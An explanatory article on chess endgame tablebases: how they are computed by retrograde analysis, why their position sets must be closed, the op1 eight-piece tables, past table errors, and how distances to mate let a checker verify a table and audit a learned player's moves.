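# Checking a learned player against a complete table of optimal moves: what chess tablebases can and cannot certify

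## What a tablebase is and how it can check a learned player

A chess tablebase gives the result of every position in a limited class, usually all the positions that a given handful of pieces can form. The result is the outcome under perfect play by both sides (a win, a draw or a loss), and many tables also give the number of moves a win takes. Programmers compute these entries from the rules of chess by working backwards from checkmate, without using recorded games or training. Players use tablebases to study endgames, and chess programs look positions up in them during a game. A tablebase can also be used to check a player that learned chess by training. For any position in the table, anyone can compare the player's move with the table and see whether it is a mistake.

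The method dates from the 1960s. *On the Application of Dynamic Programming to the Determination of Optimal Play* (Bellman, 1964), written for the RAND Corporation, outlined how dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving the smaller ones inside it, could find optimal play in most endgames of kings and pawns, and probably in all of checkers. Thomas Ströhlein then computed tables for his 1970 doctoral thesis. *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020) lists king and rook against king among them, along with the much harder king and queen against king and rook. Ken Thompson used a table of that harder endgame in a 1977 match against the grandmaster Walter Browne. By 2005 the tables covered six pieces, counting both kings. A team at Moscow State University finished almost all seven-piece endgames in 2012, and Ronald de Man and Bojun Guo completed a far more compact seven-piece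 set in 2018. Work on eight pieces is still under way.

### State, policy, value and distance to mate

King and rook against a lone king is about the simplest endgame in which the stronger side needs a plan. Its king and rook must push the other king to the edge of the board and mate it there. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) computes a table for this endgame from scratch and counts 175,168 legal positions with the rook's side to move and 223,944 with the lone king to move. No win needs more than sixteen moves.

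A state is all the information needed to determine what can happen next under the rules. In the rook endgame, it consists of the squares of the three pieces and the side to move. In other chess positions, it can also include whether a player may still castle, whether a pawn may capture *en passant* (legal only on the move right after an enemy pawn's double step), and how many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. So two boards that look the same can be different states. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024), a paper on what it means to solve a game, likewise includes any repetition counters in its definition of a position.

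A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. In chess the actions are moves, and anything that picks a legal move in every state has a policy, whether it is a grandmaster, a program or a method that chooses moves at random.

The value of a state is its result when both sides play perfectly from there. Write v(s) = +1 if the side to move can force a win, 0 if the result is a draw, and −1 if the opponent can force a win. What one side gains the other loses, so the sign flips when the turn passes. For every state s in which the game is still going on,

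v(s) = the maximum, over all legal moves a, of −v(T(s, a)),

where T(s, a) is the state that move a produces. This equation defines the value of each state through the values of the states one move later, down to finished games, where the rules give the result directly. It also gives the test of a move. A move a is good enough in state s exactly when −v(T(s, a)) = v(s), and a policy whose moves all pass is optimal in the sense that it never gives anything away.

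In an endgame with king and rook against a lone king, suppose White has the rook, is to move, and can win, so v(s) = +1. If White puts the rook on an undefended square next to the black king, Black can take it, which leaves two bare kings and a draw. The new state has value 0, and −0 is not +1, so the move fails the check. A move that preserves the win leaves Black in a lost state with value −1, and −(−1) = +1, so it passes.

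Distance to mate is the number of moves to checkmate when the winner mates as fast as possible and the loser delays as long as possible. It is a finer measure than the value, because two winning moves can both keep the value at +1 while one leaves mate five moves away and the other twelve.

### What a win rate leaves out

Plaat's textbook on games and machine learning, *Learning to Play* (2026), distinguishes three ways of representing a policy or a value function in a computer. A programmer can write a formula, store a table with an entry for every case, or, when there are too many cases to store, fit a neural network, which is a formula with far fewer adjustable numbers (weights) than there are states. A tablebase is a stored table, while a learned player uses a fitted network. Training adjusts the weights, often on games that the program plays against itself, until the network's preferences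 among moves, or its estimates of who is winning, lead to good play. The network can then respond to states that never came up in training, but its answers are approximations, and good training results do not establish that the answer in any particular state is right.

Some learned players take their move straight from the network, but the strongest ones also search, looking ahead through possible continuations before they choose. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) describes AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, as having learned by self-play and combined its learning with a search that samples continuations, and Leela Chess Zero as an open community project that uses a neural network. Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine of the older search tradition, now uses a learned network to score positions inside its search. A table can check all of these players in the same way,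 because each takes a position and returns a move, and the table can grade that move without anyone examining how the player chose it.

These players are extremely strong. *PAWN* (2026) puts the original Stockfish at 2747 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, and Stockfish 18 at 3692. At that gap, the older program would be expected to win none of a hundred games. But an Elo rating, like a win rate, summarises results against particular opponents in the states that happened to arise, and both limits can hide errors.

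A thousand games of the rook endgame, each won within sixteen moves, contain at most 16,000 decisions by the rook's side. That is less than a tenth of the 175,168 states, even if no state repeats. A player could win all thousand games and still lose the rook in a state that never came up. Real matches cover full chess, where the fraction of states visited is negligible.

A player's score depends on its opponents, because a mistake lowers the score only if the opponent exploits it. Garrido Merchán gives an extreme example from Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid to line up four. A language model wrote the weights of a small network by reasoning from the rules. The network was therefore not trained, but its win rate means the same thing as a trained player's. Against an opponent that moved at random, it won 99.8 per cent of its games when it went first and 99.5 per cent when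 it went second. Against a program that searched four turns ahead, it lost all 800 games.

Beating an opponent that moves at random is not enough to certify a player. Stronger opponents expose more errors, and a player that beats all of them probably makes few gross ones. But that is only an estimate, and the opponents may share a blind spot with the player. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, notes that programs of superhuman strength exist for chess, Go, shogi and Othello, but that they cannot solve their games perfectly.

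### Which kind of solution a check needs

People call a game "solved" in several senses, most of which don't help in checking a player. *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994) set out three degrees of solution that researchers still use.

A game is ultra-weakly solved when the value of its starting position is known. The standard example is Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex cannot end in a draw and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a winning strategy, but this proof doesn't provide the strategy.

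A weak solution adds a strategy that secures the starting position's value against any opposition, using reasonable computing resources. Allis notes that without the limit on resources, chess could already be called weakly solved, since searching the whole tree of possible games would in principle produce such a strategy. Takizawa weakly solved Othello, showing that perfect play leads to a draw and providing a program that never loses. But a player with a weak solution does not necessarily know how to win after an opponent's mistake, as Heule and Rothkrantz point out in *Solving games*. A weak solver of tic-tac-toe, for example, only has to draw, even if the opponent makes a mistake that would let it win.

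A strong solution covers every legal position, including those that arise only through bad play. Allis already counted many chess endgames as strongly solved. Outside chess, *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware* (Böck, 2025) describes an 89.6-gigabyte table of every position in standard Connect Four, produced in 47 hours on a single processor core. Chess as a whole remains unsolved to any of these degrees, but the endgame tables are strong solutions of small parts of it.

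A table used to check a learned player must be a strong solution because the player makes mistakes. Its games reach states that no perfect player would allow, where it may well err again, and a weak solution may have no entry for those states.

Takizawa proposes a smaller alternative to a strong solution, called a semi-strong solution. It covers the positions that can arise when at least one of the two players always makes a designated optimal move, whatever the other does. For Connect Four, it is thousands of times smaller than a strong solution. It is enough for a program that plays from the solution itself, but not for grading another player, because the game can leave the covered positions. This can happen when the learned player and its opponent both err. It can also happen when the learned player makes no error, because the solution designates one optimal move where several may exist,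 and the learned player may choose a different one.

For the same reason, the table should store the value of every position instead of a single recommended move, since grading against one move would penalize equally good alternatives. *Strongly solved Ostle*, a study of a recent board game, points out that anyone who has the values of all positions can find a winning strategy by looking up the positions after each legal move. The same lookup grades any move and shows how much a bad one worsens the outcome.

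### Audit, override and the table's authority

Such a table can be used in two ways. The first is an audit, done before anyone relies on the player. The auditor goes through many or all of the states in the class, gets the policy's move in each, applies the rules to find the resulting state, and compares its stored value with the value before the move. For the rook's side in the small endgame, that takes 175,168 comparisons, which any laptop can handle. The result is a list of the states in which the policy fails, or a finding that there are none. Garrido Merchán found no failures in Connect Four on a reduced board of four columns and five rows, where another hand-written network achieved the correct result from all 104,399 unfinished positions. For the full-sized board, he could report only win rates.

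An override works during play. When the learned player chooses a move, the surrounding program looks it up in the table, and if the move gives away a win or a draw, the program forbids it or substitutes a better one. The table must be available and fast enough to consult at every turn, but the override still works if the player changes. An audit holds only for the policy the auditor examined, because further training or a different time limit on the search can produce a policy with different errors.

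Both uses treat the table as the authority and the learned player as the thing under test, because the table's entries follow from the rules of the game. Two programmers working independently from the same rules on the same class of positions must arrive at the same values, and if they differ, at least one of them has made an error that someone can track down. Two training runs normally produce different networks, and comparing them doesn't settle whether either is right. A second network could be used to judge the first, but it might have learned the same mistakes from similar games. A table is computed without using any games. It can still be wrong because of a programming bug or a damaged file, but such faults have no particular reason to coincide with the learned player's.

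This authority depends on three assumptions, which the rook endgame satisfies so easily that they are hard to notice.

1. The states form a closed set. No legal action leads out of it, except into states whose values are already known. In the rook endgame the only way out is the capture of the rook, and two bare kings are a draw.
2. The transition rules are known. For every state and action, the table's builder can determine exactly what comes next. Plaat makes the same condition explicit for dynamic programming in general, whereas methods that learn from sampled experience can do without it. The rules of chess are a human invention and complete by definition, so a rook moved to h4 is on h4.
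3. The goal is fixed. The table grades moves by one definition of success, chosen before the computation began. A table built for checkmate at any length will pass a move that preserves a very long win, though under tournament rules a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

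## How the table is computed and why its positions must form a closed set

The value equation defines each state's value in terms of the values of the states one move later, so a program could in principle find any value by searching forward. In an endgame, that search tends to revisit the same positions because pieces can move back and forth. Tablebase builders instead list the positions in which the game is over and work backward from them one move at a time. This method is called retrograde analysis, and Plaat names Nine Men's Morris, Awari and checkers as games solved with its help.

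### Working backwards from checkmate

To find every position that White can win, the builder first lists all the positions in the class in which White has just given checkmate. The builder then steps back one move to positions with White to move, and marks each one as a win if at least one legal move leads to a checkmate on the list.

The next step back reaches positions with Black to move. The builder marks such a position as lost only if every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for White, because otherwise Black could play something else. The builder then marks as a win for White any position with White to move from which at least one move reaches a newly marked loss for Black. It alternates these two steps until neither marks any new positions. The same procedure with the colours reversed finds Black's wins, and the positions still unmarked are draws.

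*Formally verified tablebase generator in Coq* (2023), a post describing a table-building program and a computer-checked proof of it, lists what the procedure needs: the finished positions, every legal move out of each position, and every backward move into it. The number of positions must also be finite. The backward moves save time. A position's status can change only when one of the positions it leads to has just been marked, so the builder can check only the positions that lead to newly marked ones instead of rescanning the whole class.

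Considine (2024), in *Compressed Game Solving*, writes the same procedure as a pair of equations on sets. Let P be the set of all positions and T the set of those in which the game is over. Let Wᵢ be the positions in which the player to move can force a win within i single moves (a single move is one turn by one player), and Lᵢ the positions in which the player to move will lose within i single moves against best play. Write reverse(S) for all positions that have at least one legal move into the set S. Then

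Wᵢ₊₁ = W₀ ∪ reverse(Lᵢ)

Lᵢ₊₁ = L₀ ∪ ((P \ T) \ reverse(P \ Wᵢ)),

where A \ B means everything in A that is not in B. In chess, L₀ is the set of checkmates, and W₀ is empty because a game never ends with the winner to move.

In the equation for losses, P \ Wᵢ contains every position that is not yet a known win for the player to move, so reverse(P \ Wᵢ) contains every position with a move to a position in that set. Removing these positions from the unfinished ones leaves those in which every move gives the opponent a known win. The equation is restricted to unfinished positions because of stalemate, in which a player has no legal move but is not in check. "Every move loses" is trivially true of a player with no moves, so without the restriction the table would record every stalemate as a loss, although the rules make it a draw.

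A game with seven positions is small enough to solve by hand. White moves in W1, W2 and W3, Black moves in B1, B2 and B3, and M is checkmate against Black.

| Position | Legal moves lead to | Result | Distance in single moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | none | White has won | 0 |
| W1 | M | White wins | 1 |
| B1 | W1 | White wins | 2 |
| W2 | B1, B2, B3 | White wins | 3 |
| B2 | W1, W2 | White wins | 4 |
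| W3 | B3 | draw | – |
| B3 | W3, W1 | draw | – |

Only W1 has a move to M, so W1 is a win at distance 1. All three of Black's positions have a move to W1. It is B1's only move, so B1 is lost at distance 2. B2 and B3 each have one other move, to W2 and W3 respectively, which are still unmarked, so B2 and B3 can't be marked yet. White can move from W2 to B1, so W2 is a win at distance 3. Both of B2's moves now lead to wins for White, so B2 is lost. Its distance is 4, because Black wants to delay and will choose W2 (three more moves) over W1 (one more). The next round changes nothing, because W3 leads only to B3 and B3 can still move to W3.

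The leftover positions can't be called draws without an argument, because a position might lack a mark only because the builder stopped too soon. Suppose a player is to move in an unmarked position and the game isn't over. None of the player's moves leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, or the builder would have marked a win. At least one move leads to a position that is not won for the opponent, or the builder would have marked a loss. That move must therefore lead to another unmarked position, so neither player can force the other out of the unmarked positions. In the small game, Black answers every visit to B3 by going back to W3. Unlike a win, which always traces back to a checkmate, a draw may have no final position, although in real chess the rule on repeated positions ends such play.

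The procedure is also guaranteed to stop. The sets Wᵢ and Lᵢ never shrink and always stay within P, so they stop changing after at most as many rounds as there are positions in P.

Repeatedly checking whether every move from a position loses would be wasteful. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a standard remedy, which is to keep a counter for each position of the moves the program has not yet dealt with. The counter drops by one when a move turns out to lose, and the position is lost when the counter reaches zero. B2's counter starts at two, falls to one when the program processes W1, and reaches zero when it processes W2. B3's counter also starts at two but stops at one. The program must process positions in order of increasing distance, or the stored distances will be wrong. A position no longer needs a counter once it has a value,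 so the value and the counter can use the same memory. With this kind of bookkeeping, as Considine notes, the total work grows only in proportion to the number of positions, though achieving this takes a good deal of engineering when the sets do not fit in memory.

For the largest tables, even one counter per position takes a lot of space. Ronald de Man, whose earlier program produced the seven-piece set of 2018, has written a new one for eight pieces that uses single bits instead. He announced it under the forum name syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026). The program works backward from each batch of new wins to collect positions that might be lost, then checks every move from each candidate to confirm that it is lost. In the small game, B3 would become a candidate once W1 was a known win, but would fail the check because it can move to W3.

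### What a missing move does to the table

Each position's mark depends on the marks of the positions one move later, so the builder needs a value for every position that a legal move can reach. The positions must therefore form a closed set, and the small game shows what happens if they don't.

Suppose the builder leaves out W3, and therefore also Black's move from B3 to W3. Black's only remaining move from B3 is to W1, so the table lists B3 as a loss for Black at distance 2 and no longer contains any draws. An audit against that table would accept White's move from W2 to B3, even though that move actually gives up the win.

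If W3 is restored and B1 is left out instead, along with White's move to it from W2, White's remaining moves from W2 go to B2 and B3. B2 is lost only if W2 is won, and W2 can now be won only through B2, so the computation marks neither and both are wrongly recorded as draws. In general, a missing defence can create false wins and a missing attack can create false draws, and either error can spread back to every earlier position that depends on it.

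Including positions that no game could reach does not make the table's other entries wrong, because a position's value depends only on what can follow it. Another forum member noticed that the longest win for White in De Man's table for four knights against two rooks starts from an impossible position, in which two knights give check at once. De Man had noticed too, and he kept such positions so that his statistics would stay comparable with other people's. These positions can still mislead anyone who reads off the longest win, or who wants to know what share of reachable positions a player gets wrong.

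A single chess ending is usually not closed. In king, rook and pawn against king and rook, for example, a capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, and a promotion can lead to king, queen and rook against king and rook. The set of all positions with at most seven pieces is closed, because no chess move adds a piece to the board. Builders therefore compute endings in order of piece count. Within each size they start with the pawnless endings, for which they need only the smaller tables, to look up captures. Endings with one pawn come next, because their promotions lead to pawnless endings, followed by endings with two pawns, and so on up to six pawns in the eight-piece case.

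Players nearly always promote to a queen, so a builder might compute fewer endings by ignoring underpromotion, which is promotion to a rook, bishop or knight. *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess, gives the saving for king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. If all promotions are allowed, each pawn can stay a pawn or become one of four pieces. The three white pawns then have 35 combinations and the black pawn has five possibilities, so the builder needs 35 × 5 = 175 endings, counting the original one. If only queens are allowed, White can have zero to three new queens and Black zero or one, so the builder needs 4 × 2 = 8 endings.

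But the smaller set is closed only if underpromotion is forbidden, and chess allows it. Positions in which underpromotion is the only way to win or survive are uncommon, but the builder would get them wrong, along with some of the positions that lead to them. Using the smaller set eliminates about 95 per cent of the endings, but nobody can trust a particular entry without checking whether its result depends on a later underpromotion.

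### Op1: a smaller set that is still closed

Marc Bourzutschky found a subset of the eight-piece positions that needs no such compromise. It consists of positions with at least one opposing pair, meaning a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file that stand in each other's way. A white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7 are an opposing pair, but a white pawn on a3 and a black pawn on a2 are not, because they have already passed each other. From 2025 Bourzutschky worked with Niklas Fiekas to bring the tables for these positions to Lichess.

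The op1 set contains eight-piece positions with at least one opposing pair of pawns. Neither pawn of the pair can promote before a capture, and any capture leads to a seven-piece ending whose value is already known. Lichess describes op1 as closed under non-capturing moves, so op1 and the seven-piece tables together form a closed set. The builder starts with endings in which the pair are the only pawns, because these need no other eight-piece table. Endings with an extra pawn come next. If that pawn promotes without a capture, the pair is still in place, and the new position belongs to an op1 ending that the builder has already finished.

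A 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi reached such a position, with a white pawn on g5 and black pawns on g6 and f7. The g-pawns are the opposing pair. Black's f-pawn might promote to any of four pieces, and each choice leads to an op1 ending with two pawns. The table shows that White was winning, though the game ended in a draw.

The published set leaves out lopsided positions in which one side has only a king and a pawn. It is still closed under moves without captures, because those moves never change how many pieces each side has.

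Restricting the pawns also makes the set much smaller. Two pawns of opposite colours can stand on the board in 48 × 47 = 2,256 ways, but only 120 of those are opposing pairs, fifteen on each of the eight files. In total, op1 has about 5.0 × 10¹⁴ legal positions, or 1.3 per cent of the eight-piece total. Yet about half of the eight-piece endgames that people reach are op1, so the table is far more useful for checking a player's endgames than the 1.3 per cent suggests. Lichess gives a likely reason for this: a game starts with eight opposing pairs, and at least one often survives until few pieces are left. The table also covers some famous positions. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, analysts took about thirty years to establish that 66...Bh1 was the only move that held the draw, which the table confirms.

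A builder can also process each placement of the pair separately, which keeps memory use low. Ajedrecista (2026), in *Tablebase suggestion*, quotes de Man's figure of 82.5 gigabytes of working memory for op1 at one byte per position. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo generated the full seven-piece set in 2018 on two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. De Man's corresponding figure for nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs is only 1.2 gigabytes, because each placement fixes four pawns and leaves only five pieces to move, compared with six in op1. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have computed the nine-piece endings of this kind that have no other pawns. They chose positions in which any capture leads to an op1 ending, so the new tables depend on op1 just as op1 depends on the seven-piece set.

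### What an entry has to record

The builder must also decide what counts as one position. If an entry covers two states with different values, it will be wrong for at least one of them.

Defining a repeated position in the laws of chess raises the same problem. *Draw by repetition in FIDE chess rules* quotes the international federation's 2018 wording, which requires the pieces, the side to move and the possible moves of all the pieces to be the same. The rule lists castling separately because two positions can have the same possible moves but different castling rights. A king whose path is blocked has the same moves this turn with or without the right to castle, but once the path clears, it can castle only if it has kept that right.

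A complete game state also includes the history of the game, because of the repetition rule, but Kryukov argues in *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* (2025) that a table can omit it. A winner who plays perfectly never repeats a position, and in a drawn position a repetition changes nothing. The count of moves since the last capture or pawn move is harder to omit if the table is to respect the fifty-move rule. Considine writes each position as a string with one character per square and uses extra characters for special rights, one for a pawn that can be taken *en passant* and one for a rook that may still castle.

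Most builders leave out positions with castling rights, which make up about 0.18 per cent of the eight-piece total. The table is still closed without them, because lost castling rights never return, so a position without them leads only to others without them. Kryukov counts 211 three-piece positions with castling rights, all of which must belong to the endgame of king and rook against king, since castling requires a rook. Garrido Merchán's table cannot represent these positions because it distinguishes positions only by the three squares and the side to move. Someone who wanted them could build a small separate table that uses the existing one.

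*En passant* positions are about as rare, at 0.17 per cent, but a builder cannot ignore them in the same way. A double pawn step can turn an ordinary position into one, so the builder must at least work out their values while computing the others.

People can easily disagree about an encoding because they are checking different things, as happened with the game Dots and Boxes. Players take turns drawing edges on a grid, and whoever completes a box scores it and moves again. Garrido Merchán used a grid of two by two boxes and described each position by twelve bits, one for each edge. Two AI coding agents attempted the same task independently. One found that 875 of the 4,096 edge patterns could arise with more than one combination of score and side to move, and it declined to claim exact play from the twelve bits alone. The other checked all 5,101 reachable pairs of edge pattern and score and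 found no pattern that lacked a single move correct at every score. Garrido Merchán reported both findings without deciding between them.

The twelve bits are enough to choose a move but not to store the result. Suppose one edge and one box remain. A player who leads 2–1 takes the box and wins 3–1, while a player who trails 1–2 takes it and draws. The edges are the same but the values differ, so a table of values needs the score. The best move is the same in both cases, and this holds throughout the game, because a move that gains as many of the remaining boxes as possible is right whatever the score so far.

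Positions that are equivalent by symmetry can share one entry. If there are no pawns and no castling rights, the pieces move the same way after any rotation or reflection of the board, and swapping the colours along with the side to move makes no difference either, so one entry can cover up to sixteen positions. Pawns move in only one direction, so positions with pawns allow only the left–right reflection and the colour swap. Kryukov counts each set of equivalent positions once, so he finds only 368,079 positions for all the three-piece endings together, fewer than Garrido Merchán's 399,112 for the rook endgame alone.

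### How fast the tables grow

Kryukov's counts are exact for his definition of a legal position. The number of endings (different sets of pieces) comes from de Man's forum thread.

| Pieces, including kings | Endings | Legal positions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 368,079 |
| 4 | 30 | 125,246,598 |
| 5 | 110 | 25,912,594,054 |
| 6 | 365 | 3,787,154,440,416 |
| 7 | 1,001 | 423,836,835,667,331 |
| 8 | 2,520 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 |

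Going from seven pieces to eight multiplies the number of positions by about ninety. The number grows similarly in other games. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (van Rijn and Vis, 2016) counted 160,068 positions with two pieces and about 9.7 billion with four in that Chinese game. Since the work of retrograde analysis grows with the number of positions, each added piece multiplies the work by roughly the same factor as the table size. Considine tried to avoid this growth by working on compressed sets of positions instead of single positions. For the board game Breakthrough, sets of n positions took up only about n^0.5 to n^0.7 in space, but the gains for chess were more modest.

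The op1 tables occupy 63 tebibytes (about 69 terabytes), a little over one bit per position. Bourzutschky, in the United States, had no fast connection for uploading them, so the data crossed the Atlantic on three hard drives. De Man estimates that a full eight-piece set, with the results and a measure of distance, would take 1.5 to 2 petabytes, more than twenty times as much. The largest files would be about 5 terabytes each.

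The computation no longer needs a supercomputer, since his generator can build the largest pawnless tables with 128 gigabytes of memory, keeping the rest of the data on disk. By early June 2026 he had reported three finished eight-piece tables: six knights against a bare king, four knights against two rooks, and five knights against a queen. These combinations are unlikely in a game, but their tables are smaller because swapping identical pieces gives the same position. For four knights against two rooks, this makes the table 24 × 2 = 48 times smaller, and building it took about five hours and forty minutes. Scaling up from that, he estimated that the largest pawnless tables would take about twelve and a half days each and the largest tables with one pawn about a month.

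Koistinen (2026), in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, was more hopeful, suggesting that 150 hard disks and five hours per computation might produce the full set in about three years, and planned an attempt for that summer. De Man called five hours far too optimistic and expected the full set to take many decades on a single machine like his own. The 792 endings with exactly one pawn would alone take over sixty years at a month each. These endings take more work to compute because the program must also consult the positions that follow a pawn move, including a promotion. There are far more of these than positions that follow a capture, because all eight pieces remain on the board.

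Many machines could share the work because no pawnless ending depends on another of the same size. Once those are done, the one-pawn endings can be computed independently of each other too. A third participant guessed that about a hundred machines could finish within a year, for hundreds of thousands of dollars. De Man thought the harder problem was finding someone willing to host two petabytes of data. Koistinen replied that he could afford to host it but would rather find a university to do so.

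## How a table can be wrong and how its correctness is established

De Man's table for four knights against two rooks classifies about 567 billion positions, far too many for anyone to look through. Anyone who uses one of its values relies on the encoding of the rules, the program that generated the table, the hardware, the compression, the stored file and the code that reads the file. A fault in any of these can produce a wrong value with no visible sign of the error.

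In *Data Assurance in Opaque Computations*, Hurd and Haworth surveyed the errors reported in endgame tables up to 2009. They found few, and most did not last long.

### Errors in the rules and at the edge of a class

Several of the older errors came from positions just outside the class. In 1986 Ken Thompson published a table for king, queen and pawn against king and queen that assumed no underpromotion, and he warned that it was correct only on that assumption. Stiller later found an apparent error in it, which turned out to be caused by the missing underpromotions. E. A. Komissarchik had already computed the same ending with the white pawn on g7. According to Haworth (2009), Komissarchik used chess reasoning instead of a table for the positions after promotion, and so missed cases in which Black, to move against two queens, does not lose. Komissarchik's table still helped David Bronstein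 win an adjourned game in 1975, but a mostly correct table is not enough for an auditor who treats every entry as final.

In 1987 Jaap van den Herik and two colleagues attempted a six-piece ending, rook and pawn against bishop and pawn, with the pawns blocked on a2 and a3. Because the pawns blocked each other, only captures could lead to a different ending, but the team had no tables for those smaller endings. They wrote rules of thumb to judge them instead, and disclosed that they had done so. R. Sattler found mistakes in the rules and the results the following year, and the team published refined statistics.

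Later programs had the smaller tables but handled them wrongly. Christoph Wirth's 1999 tables came from his program RetroEngine, which assumed that the loser would never make a capture that leads to a smaller ending. Some of its distances were therefore one move too long. Another generator, FEG, did not record checkmates in endings where White never has a win longer than one move. In king and two knights against king, for example, White cannot force mate from a normal position, but mating positions exist, and FEG treated the whole ending as one that White could never win. The fault affected seven four-piece tables, 35 five-piece tables built on them, and many of Marc Bourzutschky's six-piece tables before he noticed it. *Formally Verified Endgame Tables* (Leslie-Hurd, 2013) lists a second FEG bug that let rooks, bishops and queens jump over pawns.

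A generator can also miss wins by stopping too early. For some endings, this happens if it adds wins from smaller tables only at the round matching their length and quits at the first round without a new win. In the ending of king, queen and rook against king, White never needs more than six moves, and a generator finds no new wins after six rounds. But if Black captures the queen, the remaining rook endgame can take sixteen moves to win. Hurd, in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, therefore had to continue to sixteen rounds before he could prove that nothing was missing.

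### Errors in the machine, the file and the reader

Jonathan Schaeffer's team ran into nearly every kind of hardware and software fault while computing ten-piece tables for checkers. The move to 64-bit arithmetic had introduced mistakes into their code, and a compiler was silently using 32-bit arithmetic inside 64-bit calculations. They also found errors in processors, memory and disks. The team added a checksum, a short number computed from the data, to every disk block so that they could detect later changes to the block.

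An intact file can still give wrong answers if a program reads it incorrectly. Some of Eugene Nalimov's chess tables, the most common ones at the time of the survey, used one byte per position and others used two. The reading code could not detect the format and had to be configured by hand, so mismatches occurred. The checkers program KingsRow lost a drawn game at the 2002 computer world championship because of faulty reading code, which put it out of contention for the title. A chess program that reads distances to the next capture or pawn move as distances to mate may fail to take an undefended rook. Because the capture is one move away, the program treats the current position as one move from mate, while the position after the capture is still some moves from mate.

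Newer formats depend even more on the reading code. In the table for four knights against two rooks, White to move can draw by an immediate capture in about 97 billion positions. De Man, who posts as syzygy, lets the compression program store such a position as a loss when this makes the file smaller. That entry is false on its own, so the reading code has to examine captures itself and use the better result. The op1 files of Lichess mark draws and losses the same way, and the reading code tells them apart by looking up the position with the colours swapped.

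Hurd and Haworth recommend that each file include a checksum, a description of what its numbers mean (including the measure of distance and any move-count rule), and an account of how its author produced and tested it. This would prevent many misreadings, but it would not show whether the original numbers were correct.

### Why one-step consistency is not enough

The most obvious test is to compare each entry with the entries for the positions one move later. Nalimov ran a separate check after generating each table and found faults in some of them. But Hurd and Haworth point out that the checking program shared 80 per cent of its code with the generator, so an error in the shared code could go unnoticed. They also cite Schaeffer's warning that a check confined to one ending will miss wrong values taken from another.

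In the seven-position game from the previous section, a builder who left out W3 got a false loss for Black at B3. A checker that uses the same faulty list of moves will accept this result, because the list lacks Black's move from B3 to W3. A checker with its own list will find the move and detect that the table has no entry for W3.

But even with a complete list of moves, a check can accept a false table if the table stores only wins, draws and losses. W3 and B3 are both draws, because White's only move from W3 leads to B3 and Black can always go back. Suppose a table wrongly lists both as wins for White. Since v gives the result for the side to move, the false entries are v(W3) = +1 and v(B3) = −1. The value equation for W3 holds:

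−v(B3) = −(−1) = +1 = v(W3).

From B3, Black can move to W3 or W1, and the table now lists both as wins for White. So this equation holds too:

max(−v(W3), −v(W1)) = max(−1, −1) = −1 = v(B3).

The only other position with a move to B3 is W2, which is a win for White anyway. The table therefore satisfies every equation in the game, but it is still false. An auditor who used it would again accept the move from W2 to B3, even though it gives up White's win.

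The opposite error also satisfies all the equations. With v(W3) = −1 and v(B3) = +1, the table lists both positions as wins for Black, even though the game contains no checkmate against White. The equations only require W3 and B3 to have opposite values, and zero for both is just one way to meet that requirement. In each false table, the two entries are consistent with each other, but neither leads to a checkmate. Correct retrograde analysis never produces such a pair, because it marks wins only by working back from finished games. But anyone testing the finished table cannot assume that the analysis was correct.

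### How distances expose the error

Suppose the table also gives the number of single moves to checkmate. Let d(s) be this distance for a win by White, with d(s) = ∞ if White has no forced win. The distance must be 0 when Black is checkmated and ∞ when the game has ended any other way. In every unfinished position,

d(s) = 1 + the smallest d among the next positions, if White is to move;

d(s) = 1 + the largest d among the next positions, if Black is to move.

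For the false win, the first line gives d(W3) = 1 + d(B3). Black can move from B3 to W3, so the second line makes d(B3) at least 1 + d(W3). Together they require d(W3) to be at least 2 + d(W3), which is impossible for a finite number. Any finite distances entered for the two positions will therefore fail at least one of the local tests, and only ∞ will pass them all.

Suppose the tests hold at every position. If d(s), the distance to a win for White, is finite, White always has a move that reduces it by one, and every Black move reduces it by at least one. A whole number can't keep falling forever, so if White plays these moves, the distance must reach 0, which is checkmate. If d(s) is ∞, every White move leads to another position with ∞, and Black has at least one move to such a position unless the game is already over without a win for White. White therefore cannot force a win. A position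 is a draw if neither side has a finite distance, so draws need no separate distances. The same reasoning works for any finite game.

A checker can therefore verify the whole table by examining each position and its immediate successors once, in any order. It needs a correct list of legal moves, all the finished positions, and correct values for any positions outside the table, but no information about how the generator worked. A table of distances to the next capture or promotion, such as op1, can be checked similarly if the tables for the resulting positions have already been verified. This works because each capture or promotion starts a new count, and a game can contain only a limited number of them.

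Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, study a more general form of this problem in Markov decision processes, where a decision-maker acts and chance helps determine the next state. The value of a state is the probability of reaching a target. Giving every state a probability of one always satisfies the one-step equations, even if some states cannot reach the target. Their equations for distance have only one solution, so where the probability equations are not enough, they add distances, and sometimes a strategy, to form a certificate that a separate program can check. They proved that valid certificates guarantee the claimed bounds, and they built a formally verified checker. Checking certificates also helped them find bugs in the program that produced the certificates.

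*Automated Approach for Solving Infinite-state Polynomial Reachability Games* (2026) uses a similar idea for two-player games with infinitely many states, where no table could list the values. A function assigns a number to each state, and if these numbers satisfy certain local conditions, one player can provably force the game into a target set. Unlike distances in a finite game, such a function does not exist for every winning position.

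### Recomputing the table independently

Another way to test a table is to compute it again with a different program. Schaeffer compared his checkers tables with an independent set and found errors in both. This is good evidence that the method works, because without the comparison either team could have kept trusting its own results.

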